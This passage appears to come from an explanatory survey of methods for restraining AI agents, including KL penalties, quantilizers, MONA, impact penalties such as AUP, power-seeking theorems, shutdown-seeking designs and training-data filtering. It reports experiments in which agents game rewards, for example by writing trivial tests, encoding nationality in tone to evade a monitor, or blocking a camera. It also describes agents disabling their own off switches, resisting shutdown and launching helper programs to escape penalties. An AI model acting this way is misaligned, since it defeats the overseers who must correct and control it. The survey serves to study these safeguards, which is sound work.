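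The policy can make the penalty arbitrarily small by targeting rarer and larger rewards. If those rewards are errors, the policy scores much higher than the base model but performs no better, because nearly all of its answers are unchanged. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" here means that optimisation has achieved nothing of value, a much milder outcome than a disaster such as a blackout.

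Satisficing has the same problem. If an agent picks at random among actions that score above a threshold, and the errors in those scores are sufficiently heavy-tailed and independent of true quality, then raising the threshold eventually selects only for error. The expected true quality of the chosen action falls back to what it would have been with no selection.

If the errors are light-tailed, a small divergence allows only a small gain in average reward. If they are also independent of true quality, which has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty can make true performance arbitrarily high. So Kwa and colleagues tested which kind of tail two open reward models had. They scored 30,000 sequences of random text and 16,000 sequences written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat, and also searched for text with unusually high reward.

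Most of the results looked light-tailed, although one test with random text was ambiguous. The search for high rewards also found no exploit that required only a small KL divergence. Using the best text it found in 1% of answers would require a divergence of more than 13 nats and raise the average reward by only two or three hundredths of a point.

This is reassuring about those two models, but Kwa and colleagues expect that future rewards could have heavier tails. They also doubt that the errors are independent of quality, which their favourable theorem requires. A bounded reward would rule out the extreme case, but not ordinary reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in ways its designers would not want. Kwa and colleagues cite experiments by Leo Gao and colleagues in which a model's true performance began to fall once it had moved far enough from its base policy.

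### When the base policy is only an imitation

The penalty is also meant to keep a model close to behaviour that people trust, but the base policy is only a prediction of how people behave. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that an agent can stay close to this prediction without behaving as people would.

The theory uses an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of the behaviour it has seen and gives more weight to shorter ones. Any explanation of how the clerks behave has an altered version in which they act the same way until some unprecedented event, and afterwards do whatever maximises the agent's reward. Both versions fit the evidence equally well until the event happens, and the altered one needs only a somewhat longer program, so the imitator must give it some weight. When the event occurs, the agent can follow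 the reward-maximising policy with only a limited KL penalty, however decent the real clerks are.

The penalty depends on how simply one can describe the goal, the event and one number used in the calculation. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that this process is extraordinarily slow, because the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They give the example of self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

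In one experiment, an agent played a teacher in conversation with a student. The language model Mixtral wrote the student's replies and served as the agent's base policy. The reward was how positive each reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and an empty reply scored a neutral 0.5. The agent had a fixed limit on its total divergence from the base policy over the whole conversation, instead of a penalty for diverging.

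With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. It used much of the budget on its first few silences, after which Mixtral predicted more silence anyway, so staying silent used almost no more of it. With 10 nats, the agent partly established the same pattern. Making the conversations longer did not weaken the effect. When GPT-3.5 Turbo compared transcripts, it chose the unmodified model's over the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time, and over the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time.

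Ten nats would be enough to turn something that happens once in about 22,000 conversations into a certainty. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering a student with silence. This suggests that Mixtral overestimated how often people do so, and that the agent exploited the error. The experiment supports the limited claim that a small total divergence can permanently change an agent's behaviour. It doesn't test the theory's claim that near-optimal policies are simple, and a silent teacher is far less worrying than an agent that defeats human control.

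The objection also weakens the guarantee for quantilizers. If the base risk of one in a million describes real clerks but the agent samples from a model of clerks, the guarantee depends on the model's risk, which may be much higher in an unfamiliar situation.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any reasonably plausible explanation of human behaviour assigns to it. When the explanations disagree, some probability is left over, and this becomes the chance that the agent asks a person for help. If the true explanation is among those considered, the imitator gives no probability to actions that the people it imitates would never take, and an agent that stays close to the imitator is guaranteed to stay at least as close to those people.

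Nobody yet has a practical way to implement this method. It could also limit how far a superhuman agent outperforms people. The agent would sometimes have to wait for help, though less often over time. Even with a working version, developers would have to keep using the penalty, since anyone who can retrain the model can leave it out.

### Shorter plans with human approval

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes that conservative optimisation would significantly reduce an agent's performance, because it restricts planning and execution everywhere, and that its benefits are unlikely to justify its drawbacks. The paper is more favourable to limiting how far ahead the agent learns to plan.

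Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, develop a method of this kind, whose name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to maximise the reward for its present action plus the rewards it can expect later. If a vague letter on Monday makes a complaint less likely on Friday, Friday's reward encourages the agent to write vague letters. MONA trains each action only on

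r_I + r_A

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer might approve a clear letter because it seems likely to settle the dispute. Friday's result does not change Monday's score, so the agent can still learn long plans, but only ones whose steps make sense to the overseer.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The overseer scored whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, and then poor code that passed them. It earned high measured reward but did badly on tests the researchers kept back. The MONA model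 earned less measured reward but wrote better code.

In the second setting, the model summarised a loan application and then made a decision from the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. The ordinarily trained model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. For example, it described an English applicant's finances more negatively than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant.

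The MONA model did about as well as is possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions. The monitor mattered less than one might expect, since the ordinary model still hid nationality in one run where the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training.

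The third setting was a grid in which an agent had to push one block into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a block going in. An agent with a long planning horizon learned to obstruct the camera with one block and then push both into the hole for double the reward, whereas the MONA agent pushed in only one. Noisier approval made the good behaviour less consistent, but some planning horizon still gave strong performance without obstructing the camera.

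The protection disappears if approval depends on results. In another version of the loan task, the researchers based approval on what happened when a frozen copy of the model made the decision. The agent again learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary, because the frozen model responded to it. The overseer therefore has to judge whether a step looks sensible before seeing its results.

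All three experiments were small, and the researchers designed them to produce the problem. Two had only two steps. In the programming task, the researchers also told the model that it was a bad programmer so that training would have something to improve. The experiments show that MONA can remove a particular incentive, but not how well it would work for an agent that manages a company's invoices for months.

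MONA does not help if the agent can cheat in a single step, as the programming agent could by writing code that recognises the expected tests and returns the right answers. The agent also still has a reason to mislead the overseer about the present step, and this becomes a bigger problem as agents grow more persuasive. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step only as large as the overseer can evaluate accurately. MONA only stops reinforcement learning from rewarding plans that need several steps to work, so it does not remove goals that the model picked up elsewhere in training.

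MONA's main drawback is that the agent won't learn excellent strategies that people don't recognise as good. During its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo made a move that top players first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for current systems, because they think the risks are still limited and would try better monitoring first. They developed it for agents whose plans people can no longer judge. Go has exact rules for who wins, so people could tell by the end of the game that AlphaGo's move had worked, but an equally strange change to the grid's safety thresholds might look successful until the first serious fault.

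## The view that an agent should avoid large effects and gains in power

Quantilizers and KL penalties keep an agent close to behaviour that people already trust, on the assumption that familiar behaviour has familiar effects. Designers can also penalise the effects themselves. This places no limit on how hard the agent searches for plans, but a plan that changes a great deal needs enough reward to outweigh the penalty.

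Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at each step as

r − β × d(current state, baseline state)

where r is the reward for the task, d measures how far the world has moved from some baseline, and β sets the price. Two of their examples show why they set a price instead of forbidding change. An agent crossing a room can walk around a vase and lose a second or two, but an agent making an omelette has to break eggs. A rule against irreversible changes would prevent the omelette. With a suitable β, the penalty outweighs the small gain from walking through the vase but not the large gain from cooking.

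With the penalty, the invoice agent's designers would not have to list everything it must leave alone. They would reward it for paying suppliers, and the penalty would cover changes to the supplier database, the mail archive and anything else they forgot to list. But this requires a measure d that counts an emptied bank account as a large change and the movement of a clock's hands as no change. The main proposals measure what the agent could still achieve after the change, which is close to measuring its power.

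### Power as average ability

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power in a Markov decision process. This is a model in which the world is always in one of a set of states, each action leads to the next state with fixed probabilities, and a reward function R gives every state a number. The optimal value V*(s) is the most reward an agent can expect if it starts in state s and discounts rewards t steps away by γᵗ, where γ is between 0 and 1. The definition is

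POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over R of [V*(s) − R(s)]

The subtraction removes the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect. The fraction stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Power is therefore how well the agent could do on average at a randomly drawn goal.

Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. A switched-off agent stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2, the average of a single draw. An agent that can choose the better of two states and stay there has a power of 2/3, the expected maximum of two draws.

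Their theorems compare actions that lead to different sets of options. They take any reward function and count how many ways of shuffling its rewards among the states favour each action. If turning right gives the agent a copy of every option it would have on the left, each shuffle that favours left has a matching shuffle that favours right, so no more than half of the shuffles can favour left. An agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited run also tends to end up where there are more long-run outcomes to choose from, and shutdown offers only one. In Pac-Man, most reward functions favour staying alive, even though most of them look nothing like the game's score.

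This result makes part of the instrumental convergence thesis precise, but it is about optimal policies in finite environments. Turner and colleagues note that learned policies are rarely optimal and that in most real tasks the agent can't observe everything. They expect the main conclusions to hold in these cases too, but the theorems do not prove it. The claim about "most" reward functions also gives every shuffle of the rewards equal weight, whereas developers try to choose good rewards. A policy that gains power need not take it from anyone, and Turner and colleagues say they don't yet formally understand when it would.

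Even for optimal agents, more power is not always better. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* gives an example in which one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to only 2/3, but the second is optimal with probability 2/3 and the first with probability 1/3. This could happen if one door leads to three rooms and another is a shortcut to two of them. The first door offers more choice, but the agent can usually reach the best room by the shortcut.

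The theorems therefore give designers a reason to expect pressure toward gaining power if training comes close to optimising an arbitrary reward. They don't show whether a particular trained model seeks power, or how strongly.

### Charging for lost options

A simple way to measure change is by how hard it would be to undo. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability R(x; y) of state y from state x as the expected value of γᴺ under the best policy for getting from x to y, where γ is a discount factor and N is the number of steps. Reachability is 1 if the agent is already in y and 0 if it can never get there. One possible penalty is 1 − R(current; baseline), which they call unreachability.

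Unreachability ignores the size of the damage. Any irreversible change raises it to the maximum of 1, so once the agent has broken one vase, it can break a hundred more for free. Relative reachability fixes this by averaging over every state s the agent might want to reach:

d = average over s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

If the agent could reach ten states from the baseline and there is no discounting, the penalty is 0.1 for an action that cuts off one of those states and 0.4 for an action that cuts off four.

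Krakovna and colleagues tested this in gridworlds, small simulated rooms made of squares. In one, a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner where nobody can retrieve it, and a slightly longer route pushes it sideways. Strictly speaking, both pushes are irreversible, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box. An agent penalized for unreachability therefore took the short route, while an agent penalized using relative reachability took the longer one.

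The other gridworlds tested the choice of baseline. The obvious baseline is the state of the world when the agent starts, but the world also changes without the agent. In the sushi gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a diner who will eat it. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent with relative reachability and the starting-state baseline took the dish off the belt to prevent this.

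Designers could instead compare the world with what would have happened if the agent had never acted. This solves the sushi problem but can lead the agent to undo its own work. In a second gridworld, the agent earned a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the intact vase counted as a deviation for as long as it survived. The agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. An invoice agent built this way might stop a fraudulent payment, collect its reward, and then let the payment through.

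Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step addresses both problems, because it penalizes each change only once. But it misses delayed damage. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, nothing has broken yet, and by the time the vase breaks, the broken vase is part of the new baseline. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulate two futures, one after the action and one after inaction, with the agent idle from then on, and compare them. With this change, relative reachability avoided the bad behaviour in all three gridworlds. They call passing these tests a bare minimum, since there may be bad incentives that nobody has tested for. The exact method also requires a perfect simulator and the reachability between every pair of states, so it works only in very small worlds.

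### Charging for gained ability

Relative reachability penalises only losses, so an agent can gain power without paying for it. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced a penalty that covers gains as well, called attainable utility preservation (AUP). The designer gives the agent some side goals, which can be random, and the agent learns how well it could pursue each one if it tried. In a slightly later version, its reward for action a is

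R(a) − λ × average over side goals i of |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(nothing)|

where R is the task reward, Qᵢ(a) is the most the agent could achieve on side goal i after taking action a, and λ sets the price.

Suppose the invoice agent has two side goals, worth 10 and 4 if it does nothing. Deleting the mail archive would leave them at 10 and 1, an average change of 1.5. Acquiring administrator rights would raise them to 16 and 10, an average change of 6. If each action earns 4 extra points on the main task and λ is 1, deleting the archive nets 2.5 points, while acquiring the rights loses 2. The agent would therefore refuse the rights but delete the archive, and a higher λ would be needed to prevent the deletion.

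Turner and colleagues argue for penalizing an agent's gains in ability as well as its losses. Nobody minds if an agent could do the right task better, but people also have to be able to correct it. If doing nothing would lead to shutdown, avoiding shutdown raises the agent's ability to achieve nearly every side goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not apply to that gain.

The researchers tested attainable utility preservation (AUP) in five gridworlds with 30 random side goals. An ordinary learning agent pushed a crate into a corner, bumped into a person and disabled its own off switch. The AUP agent avoided all three and also passed tests for the two bad incentives from the sushi and vase problems. When the researchers removed the penalty for gains in power, the agent disabled its off switch.

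A version of AUP that looked only one step ahead also disabled the switch, because its penalty for doing so was too small. With γ = 0.996, a side goal that gives 1 point for every step the agent is running is worth 250 if the agent disables the switch now, and 249 if it waits one step and disables the switch then. The penalty is the difference between these values, which is only 1, even though the real choice is between running forever and shutting down. Comparing disabling the switch with shutting down gives a penalty of 250.

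The side goals had nothing to do with crates or people, and five of them were enough in one of the tests. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that an agent's ability to pursue one goal tends to rise and fall with its ability to pursue others. AUP depends on this because the designer can't write the correct goal into the list of side goals.

Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) offered a harder test in *SafeLife 1.0*. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid live or die according to their neighbours, so a small disturbance can spread unpredictably. Wainwright and Eckersley thought impact measures needed more research before anyone could apply them to such large, changing worlds.

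Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, then tested AUP in SafeLife with a single side goal. They trained a small neural network on screens from the agent's random exploration to compress each screen into one number, and the side goal was to make that number high. The agent earned its main reward for tasks such as creating grey cells or removing red ones. The researchers separately measured how much it disturbed patterns of green cells, which its reward didn't cover.

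The results varied by task. In the easiest building task, AUP caused 28% as many side effects as the same learning algorithm without a penalty. In a task where new cells appeared at random, it caused 39% as many and earned 11% more reward. With more green cells to avoid, it caused 63% as many and earned less reward. In the task of removing red cells, it prevented only a quarter of the side effects. An agent with a cruder penalty, for any cell that differed from the starting grid, caused fewer side effects than AUP in those last two tasks, but it usually earned no reward when cells appeared at random.

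This is early work, and the researchers tested the SafeLife agents on the same levels they had trained on. None of the agents in the gridworlds or SafeLife was capable enough to look for ways around the penalty. The experiments show that a general penalty for change can prevent damage nobody listed, but not that it would restrain an agent that understood how the penalty worked.

### Overseers in place of side goals

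A language-model agent that edits software cannot practically compute how well it could pursue 30 random goals. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the structure of AUP but replaces the value functions with scores from overseers, which can be smaller models, simple safety checks or anything else that outputs a number. It also replaces the fixed penalty weight λ with one that adjusts during use.

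At each step, the agent proposes several actions, one of which is a cautious default. Each overseer scores all of them. The penalty for an action is the sum, over the overseers, of the difference between its score and the default's score. The system picks the action with the highest value of

usefulness − λ × penalty

and then observes a loss ℓ, which is 1 if the action turned out to be a violation and 0 if it did not. It updates the price by

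new λ = old λ + η(ℓ − α)

where α is the violation rate the operator will tolerate and η is the step size. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, a violation raises λ by 0.285 and a safe action lowers it by 0.015, so one violation cancels out 19 safe actions.

Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss over the first n actions is at most

α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/n

where λ₀ is the starting price and λ̄ is a price high enough that the system always chooses the default. If λ̄ were 3, λ₀ were 0 and η were 0.3, the violation rate after 300 actions could exceed the target by at most 11/300, or 3.7 percentage points. The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the situations. It does require the default to be safe in every situation, the overseers to score every other action differently from the default, and somebody to find out whether each action was a violation. They extend it to noisy and delayed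 feedback.

Their main experiment used 300 real software issues from the benchmark SWE-bench Lite. For each issue, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three patches and was allowed more steps for the more thorough ones. In about half the cases, the researchers told it to hide a security flaw in the most thorough patch. They then called Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, ten times to score each patch, which it read alongside four randomly chosen files. The least thorough patch was the default.

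When the system always chose the most thorough patch, it solved 29.0% of the issues and deployed a flawed patch in 55.0% of cases. When it always chose the default, it solved 12.0% and never deployed a flaw. The table gives results between these extremes. Its last column, calculated from the same figures, shows how many issues the system would be expected to solve by choosing randomly between the default and the most thorough patch, with the odds set to give the same rate of flaws.

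| Target rate of flaws | Actual rate of flaws | Issues solved, Overman and Bayati | Issues solved, coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% | 17.3% |
| 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |

The actual rates stayed close to the targets, as the theorem predicts, so the controller was good at limiting the number of flawed patches. But using the overseers' scores instead of a coin flip solved only about one to four more issues out of 300, apparently because the overseers were not much good at telling flawed patches from sound ones.

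The overseers seem to have helped more in *Hero of Kendrickstone*, a text adventure from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which records ethical violations. An unconstrained agent committed violations at a rate of 21.5% and earned an average reward of 54.0. With a target violation rate of 15%, the rate fell to 12.7% and the reward was 55.5. Always choosing the least harmful action earned 35.0, so using a coin flip to decide when to choose that action would probably have done worse than the overseers. With a target of 5%, the rate was 6.2% after 100 steps, which was slightly too high.

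The method suits mistakes that are frequent and tolerable. An operator who will accept one flawed patch in 20 may not accept an emptied bank account that often. Overman and Bayati say the method is less suited to very rare catastrophes, because it controls a long-run average and learns from violations after they happen.

### When doing nothing is harmful

All of these penalties compare an action with some default, so they can fail to penalize harm that a dangerous default would also have caused. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road. If the agent does nothing, the car crashes and any coffee in it spills. The agent therefore receives no extra penalty for spilling coffee while it drives.

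They suggest a better default, such as following the road, but admit that it is hard to define one that works for every task. Overman and Bayati let the designer choose the default for each setting. In their software experiment, four different defaults all kept the rate of flaws within 1.1 percentage points of the target. This is encouraging, but submitting a minimal patch is a much safer default than letting go of a steering wheel.

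An agent can also do harm by doing nothing when people need it to act. AUP never penalizes doing nothing, even if suppliers go bankrupt while they wait for payment. The task reward has to be large enough to outweigh the penalty for acting, and a cautious designer may set λ too high for that. In SafeLife, the agent stopped moving when the researchers raised λ far enough. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent becomes useful. This is sensible when idleness does little harm, but it would be a poor way to tune an agent that runs a power grid.

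### Helpers that escape the penalty

AUP measures what the agent itself could achieve, so the agent might avoid the penalty by creating something else to do the work. Suppose the invoice agent writes a small program that closes invoices by any means available, takes no further orders, and has no penalty in its own objective. The agent receives little penalty for creating the program, because on the day it starts it barely changes how well the agent could achieve its side goals. Once the program is running, a step-by-step baseline treats it as part of the world, so the agent isn't penalized for what the program does next.

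Simulating the future solves the simple version of this problem. If the program will later seize the payment system, the future with the program differs from the future without it, and the agent is penalized for the difference when it launches the program. But the simulation has to predict what the program will do. A capable agent might also design a helper that leaves the agent's own abilities exactly as they would have been but takes control of everything else. The measured change would then be close to zero, even though the company would have lost control of its bank account.

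The company can respond with an external limit, such as refusing the agent permission to launch programs. It could also change what the penalty measures. A helper that takes power from people affects their abilities even if it leaves the agent's unchanged. This is one reason to measure human power directly, as a later proposal does.

The helper problem also shows how impact penalties do on the three tests of a robust limit. They can restrain an agent whose task reward is wrong, if training makes the agent care about the penalty. They become less reliable as the agent gets better at finding changes that the measure misses. An operator can remove the limit by setting λ to zero.

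### Preferences about running time and resources

An alternative to penalizing an agent for gaining power is to give it goals that make power less useful to it. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed agents that have preferences only between outcomes in which they run for the same length of time. If the technician will switch the invoice agent off on Thursday, the agent prefers to close more invoices by then, and likewise if the shutdown will come on Friday. But it has no preference between an outcome in which it runs until Thursday and one in which it runs until Friday. Blocking the technician would take time away from invoices and gain only a longer run, which the agent does not value.

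This lack of preference is different from ordinary indifference. Suppose an agent considers 40 invoices by Thursday exactly as good as 50 by Friday. It would prefer 51 by Friday to 40 by Thursday, and that one extra invoice would be a reason to resist shutdown. Thornley's agent would still have no preference. The difficulty is training a system to have such an unusual pattern of preferences and to keep it in unfamiliar situations.

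An agent that is easily satisfied with resources could similarly have less incentive to seize power. For example, an agent might have a choice between cooperating, which gives it 1 unit of some resource for certain, and rebelling, which gives it a 10% chance of a million units and a 90% chance of nothing. If it values each unit equally, rebelling is worth 100,000 and cooperating is worth 1. If it instead values x units at x/(x + 1), each additional unit matters less than the last. Cooperating is then worth 0.5, and rebelling is worth slightly less than 0.1.

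An agent that wants little is risk-averse, and people can secure its cooperation by offering it a small amount. But they have to offer something, because if the agent expects nothing from cooperation, even a small chance of success makes rebellion worthwhile. An agent that wants little can also still behave in extreme ways. As Bostrom's paperclip example showed, it may go to great lengths to be certain of keeping a single unit of what it wants.

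### Giving the agent a goal of shutting down

Conitzer (2026) explores a stranger preference in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, building on earlier proposals for AI that seeks its own shutdown. The agent's main goal is to be switched off, and its second goal is to do useful work. Its designers make shutdown just difficult enough that a safe agent can't manage it. The agent therefore does the work, but if it becomes more capable than its designers intended, it switches itself off.

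The design uses two sandboxes, one inside the other. The agent works in the inner one, and a shutdown button sits just outside it. The outer sandbox is as strong as the designers can make it, but the inner one is deliberately weak, so that any worrying ability lets the agent out quickly. For example, if the designers fear that the agent will gain unrestricted internet access, they can set up a public website that opens the inner sandbox when anyone visits it, and tell the agent the address. To guard against manipulation, they can also let the agent out for solving puzzles about what other people are thinking, and make these puzzles easier than manipulating its users.

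This resembles a tripwire, except that the agent is motivated to set it off. The agent has a reason to use a dangerous ability at once, in a way that ends the run, whereas an agent with ordinary goals has a reason to hide the ability from its testers.

Conitzer offers an informal theorem that nobody will ever build a dangerous agent if four assumptions hold. First, every dangerous set of abilities must include enough to escape the inner sandbox. Second, developers must test an agent that can escape but is not yet dangerous, which rules out large jumps in capability. Third, that agent must immediately press the button. Fourth, the developers must then stop building stronger agents. The conclusion follows almost directly from these assumptions, which Conitzer presents mainly to show how much has to go right.

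The third assumption relies on alignment, because training might produce an agent that only appears to want shutdown. An agent that does want shutdown could also pursue it in harmful ways. It might destroy far more than itself, first create other AI systems to make sure it stays off, or delay shutdown while it rearranges the world to improve its chances. Conitzer would ask for a quick shutdown with little effect on the world, but following that instruction requires a good measure of impact, so the valve depends partly on solving the problem that AUP addresses.

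The fourth assumption may be the least realistic. If the agent switches itself off in the middle of profitable work, its owners will be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox and restart it. They could repeat this until the agent can escape only in ways they did not plan for. They might also come to depend on an agent that works well for years before it finds the button. Conitzer therefore recommends the valve only as an addition to other safety methods.

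### Preserving human power

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, turn the measurement around and make the agent's whole objective depend on what people can achieve. The agent doesn't try to learn what anyone actually wants. It uses a model of how people would behave if they had various goals, and estimates the discounted probability C that a person would attain each one. Individual power is

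I = log₂ of the sum over possible goals of C^ζ

where ζ is greater than 1 and they suggest ζ = 2. A person who can choose any one of eight outcomes with certainty has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of power. Squaring C makes reliable options count for more. Four goals that a person can each attain half the time give 4 × 0.25 = 1, or zero bits, while two certain ones give one bit.

A second formula combines the power of different people in a way that strongly protects those who have least:

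P = −log₂ of the sum over people of 2^(−ξI)

With ξ = 3, reducing one person's power from 1 bit to 0 adds 7/8 to the sum, while raising another person's from 1 bit to unlimited removes only 1/8. Even making seven other people all-powerful would not compensate for the loss. The agent estimates aggregate power over the future, giving extra weight to avoiding low points and uncertainty, and favours actions that keep it high. It does not maximise the estimate outright, because the measure will probably miss some aspects of power.

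Heitzig and Potham derive several attractive behaviours from this objective. The agent would avoid giving people more options than they can handle, because they would make more mistakes. It would sometimes ask for confirmation, because a command may be an error, but it would eventually obey. In one of their models, with a 10% error rate and a discount factor of 0.99, it would act after the order and one confirmation. It would also make binding commitments, which help people plan. These results come from small mathematical models, and the paper reports no experiments.

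Heitzig and Potham's results on the off switch are less reassuring, and they acknowledge that such an agent may sometimes refuse to be destroyed or even paused. In their model, a person has y bits of power with the agent's help and x bits without it. The agent can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. For most parameter values, it disables the destroy button, because losing its help forever would reduce human power. It leaves the pause button working unless it expects people to press either button too often, or unless y − x is too large.

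Heitzig and Potham are not sure it is undesirable for the agent to refuse to be switched off, because it refuses only when its measure of human power would otherwise fall. But that depends on the measure being right, and people most need an off switch when the agent's judgment is wrong. The agent also has more reason to refuse as it becomes more capable. An agent that the whole company relies on has a much stronger reason to disable its pause button than one that only saves the finance department an hour a week. Heitzig and Potham also expect that the agent might deceive people about one another when false beliefs would help them coordinate, or gain more power for itself than it gives to them. They mention that designers could instead use human power as a constraint on some other objective, for example by requiring that human power never fall, although there might be no available action that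 satisfies such a rule.

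## The view that dangerous abilities should be kept out of the model

An impact penalty discourages an agent from using an ability but doesn't remove the ability. Developers could instead try to build a model that lacks it. A model that has never learned how to make a virus more contagious can't use that knowledge in pursuit of a bad goal, and nobody can trick it into explaining how. This approach is a version of what Bostrom calls stunting, applied to one subject at a time.

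The more common safeguards are training a model to refuse dangerous requests and using a second model to block dangerous replies. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, point out that both leave the dangerous ability intact, so a determined user may still be able to bring it out. The problem is worst for open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Anyone can download and retrain such a model, and the developer can't recall the copies. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post from a research group that releases open models, argues that suppressing knowledge after training is plausible only when people must use the model through an interface the developer monitors.

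### Filtering the training data

Data filtering means removing material on a dangerous subject from the training data before training a model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested it in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), the paper behind that blog post, by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. They filtered out biology related to weapons. They then measured what the models had learned with a public set of multiple-choice questions that are harmless in themselves but cover related knowledge, such as how viruses spread through the air.

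The filter has two stages. The first searches for words on a blocklist, which another language model compiled from 24,453 documents on the unwanted subject. More than 90% of the training documents contain too few of these words to need the second stage, in which a small classifier estimates how likely each remaining document is to concern that subject. The classifier used less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

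For the main phase of training, O'Brien and colleagues used the blocklist alone and removed every document it caught, about 8% of the total. In a shorter final phase, they compared the blocklist alone, which removed about 9% of the documents, with the full two-stage filter, which removed about 5%. They trained every model on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), so they had to train the filtered models on some of the remaining documents twice.

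Multiple-choice tests can exaggerate what a model knows. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original questions, where blind guessing would score 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model scored each possible answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version.

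The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. But none of the models was very capable, and O'Brien and colleagues hadn't trained them to hold a conversation. The researchers accept that removing so much text might have effects that standard tests miss.

The researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, which retrains a finished model so that dangerous text scrambles its internal activity while ordinary text leaves it unchanged. In a stronger version of circuit breaking, they also disturbed the model's internal activity to provoke the unwanted behaviour, and trained the model against whatever appeared. Before any tampering, circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering on the multiple-choice questions and slightly worse on the harder version of those questions.

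When the researchers retrained the models on the missing biology, the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the circuit-breaking models could withstand. Retraining on unrelated encyclopedia text didn't affect the filtered models, but it quickly made circuit breaking ineffective. A company that adapted a circuit-broken model to its own documents could therefore accidentally remove the safeguard.

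O'Brien and colleagues don't claim that 10,000 steps is enough. Anyone with the equipment and skill to run 100 steps can probably run thousands more at little extra cost. They think good training material may be harder to obtain, since the harmless questions and documents they used cost more than $200,000 to create. Dangerous material might cost more, but nobody knows how much of it an attacker would need.

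The researchers also went further than filtering and trained models on false information about dangerous biology. This did little to slow relearning, and it often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because even false biology made the questions more familiar.

### When an agent can look things up

A model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 further questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and tested the models with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Models with circuit breaking did badly even with the abstract, so the two methods complement each other. But no combination of defences withstood testers who both retrained the model and gave it the abstract.

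This matters for agents because an agent with a search tool can find abstracts itself. Suppose a developer spends months filtering everything about database permissions out of a model's training data, and the company builds its invoice agent on that model. The agent may still learn about permissions in a minute if it can open the database manual.

O'Brien and colleagues note that when a search tool can find dangerous information, a person could use the tool directly, so the model probably adds little. This is a fair point about human misuse, but it is less reassuring about an agent whose own goals are wrong, because the agent could search for the information without any person wanting it.

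On the other hand, the researchers deliberately made the open-book test easy by asking for questions that a non-expert could answer trivially after reading the abstract. Finding one fact on a page is much easier than combining dozens of papers, noticing which steps they leave out and recovering from mistakes. A model with no background in the subject may be bad at these harder tasks even with a good library, and the test doesn't measure how bad. A more capable model would presumably need less background, which is Bostrom's worry about a system that infers a great deal from a few facts about peptides.

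Filtering therefore protects against an agent with search mainly when somebody also controls what the agent can find. O'Brien and colleagues see a possible advantage in this, because a company that runs its own model could connect it to a database of sensitive biology for trusted researchers and leave the database disconnected for everyone else. The model would lack this knowledge by default, and the company could change who has access without retraining it.

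### Filtering words instead of documents

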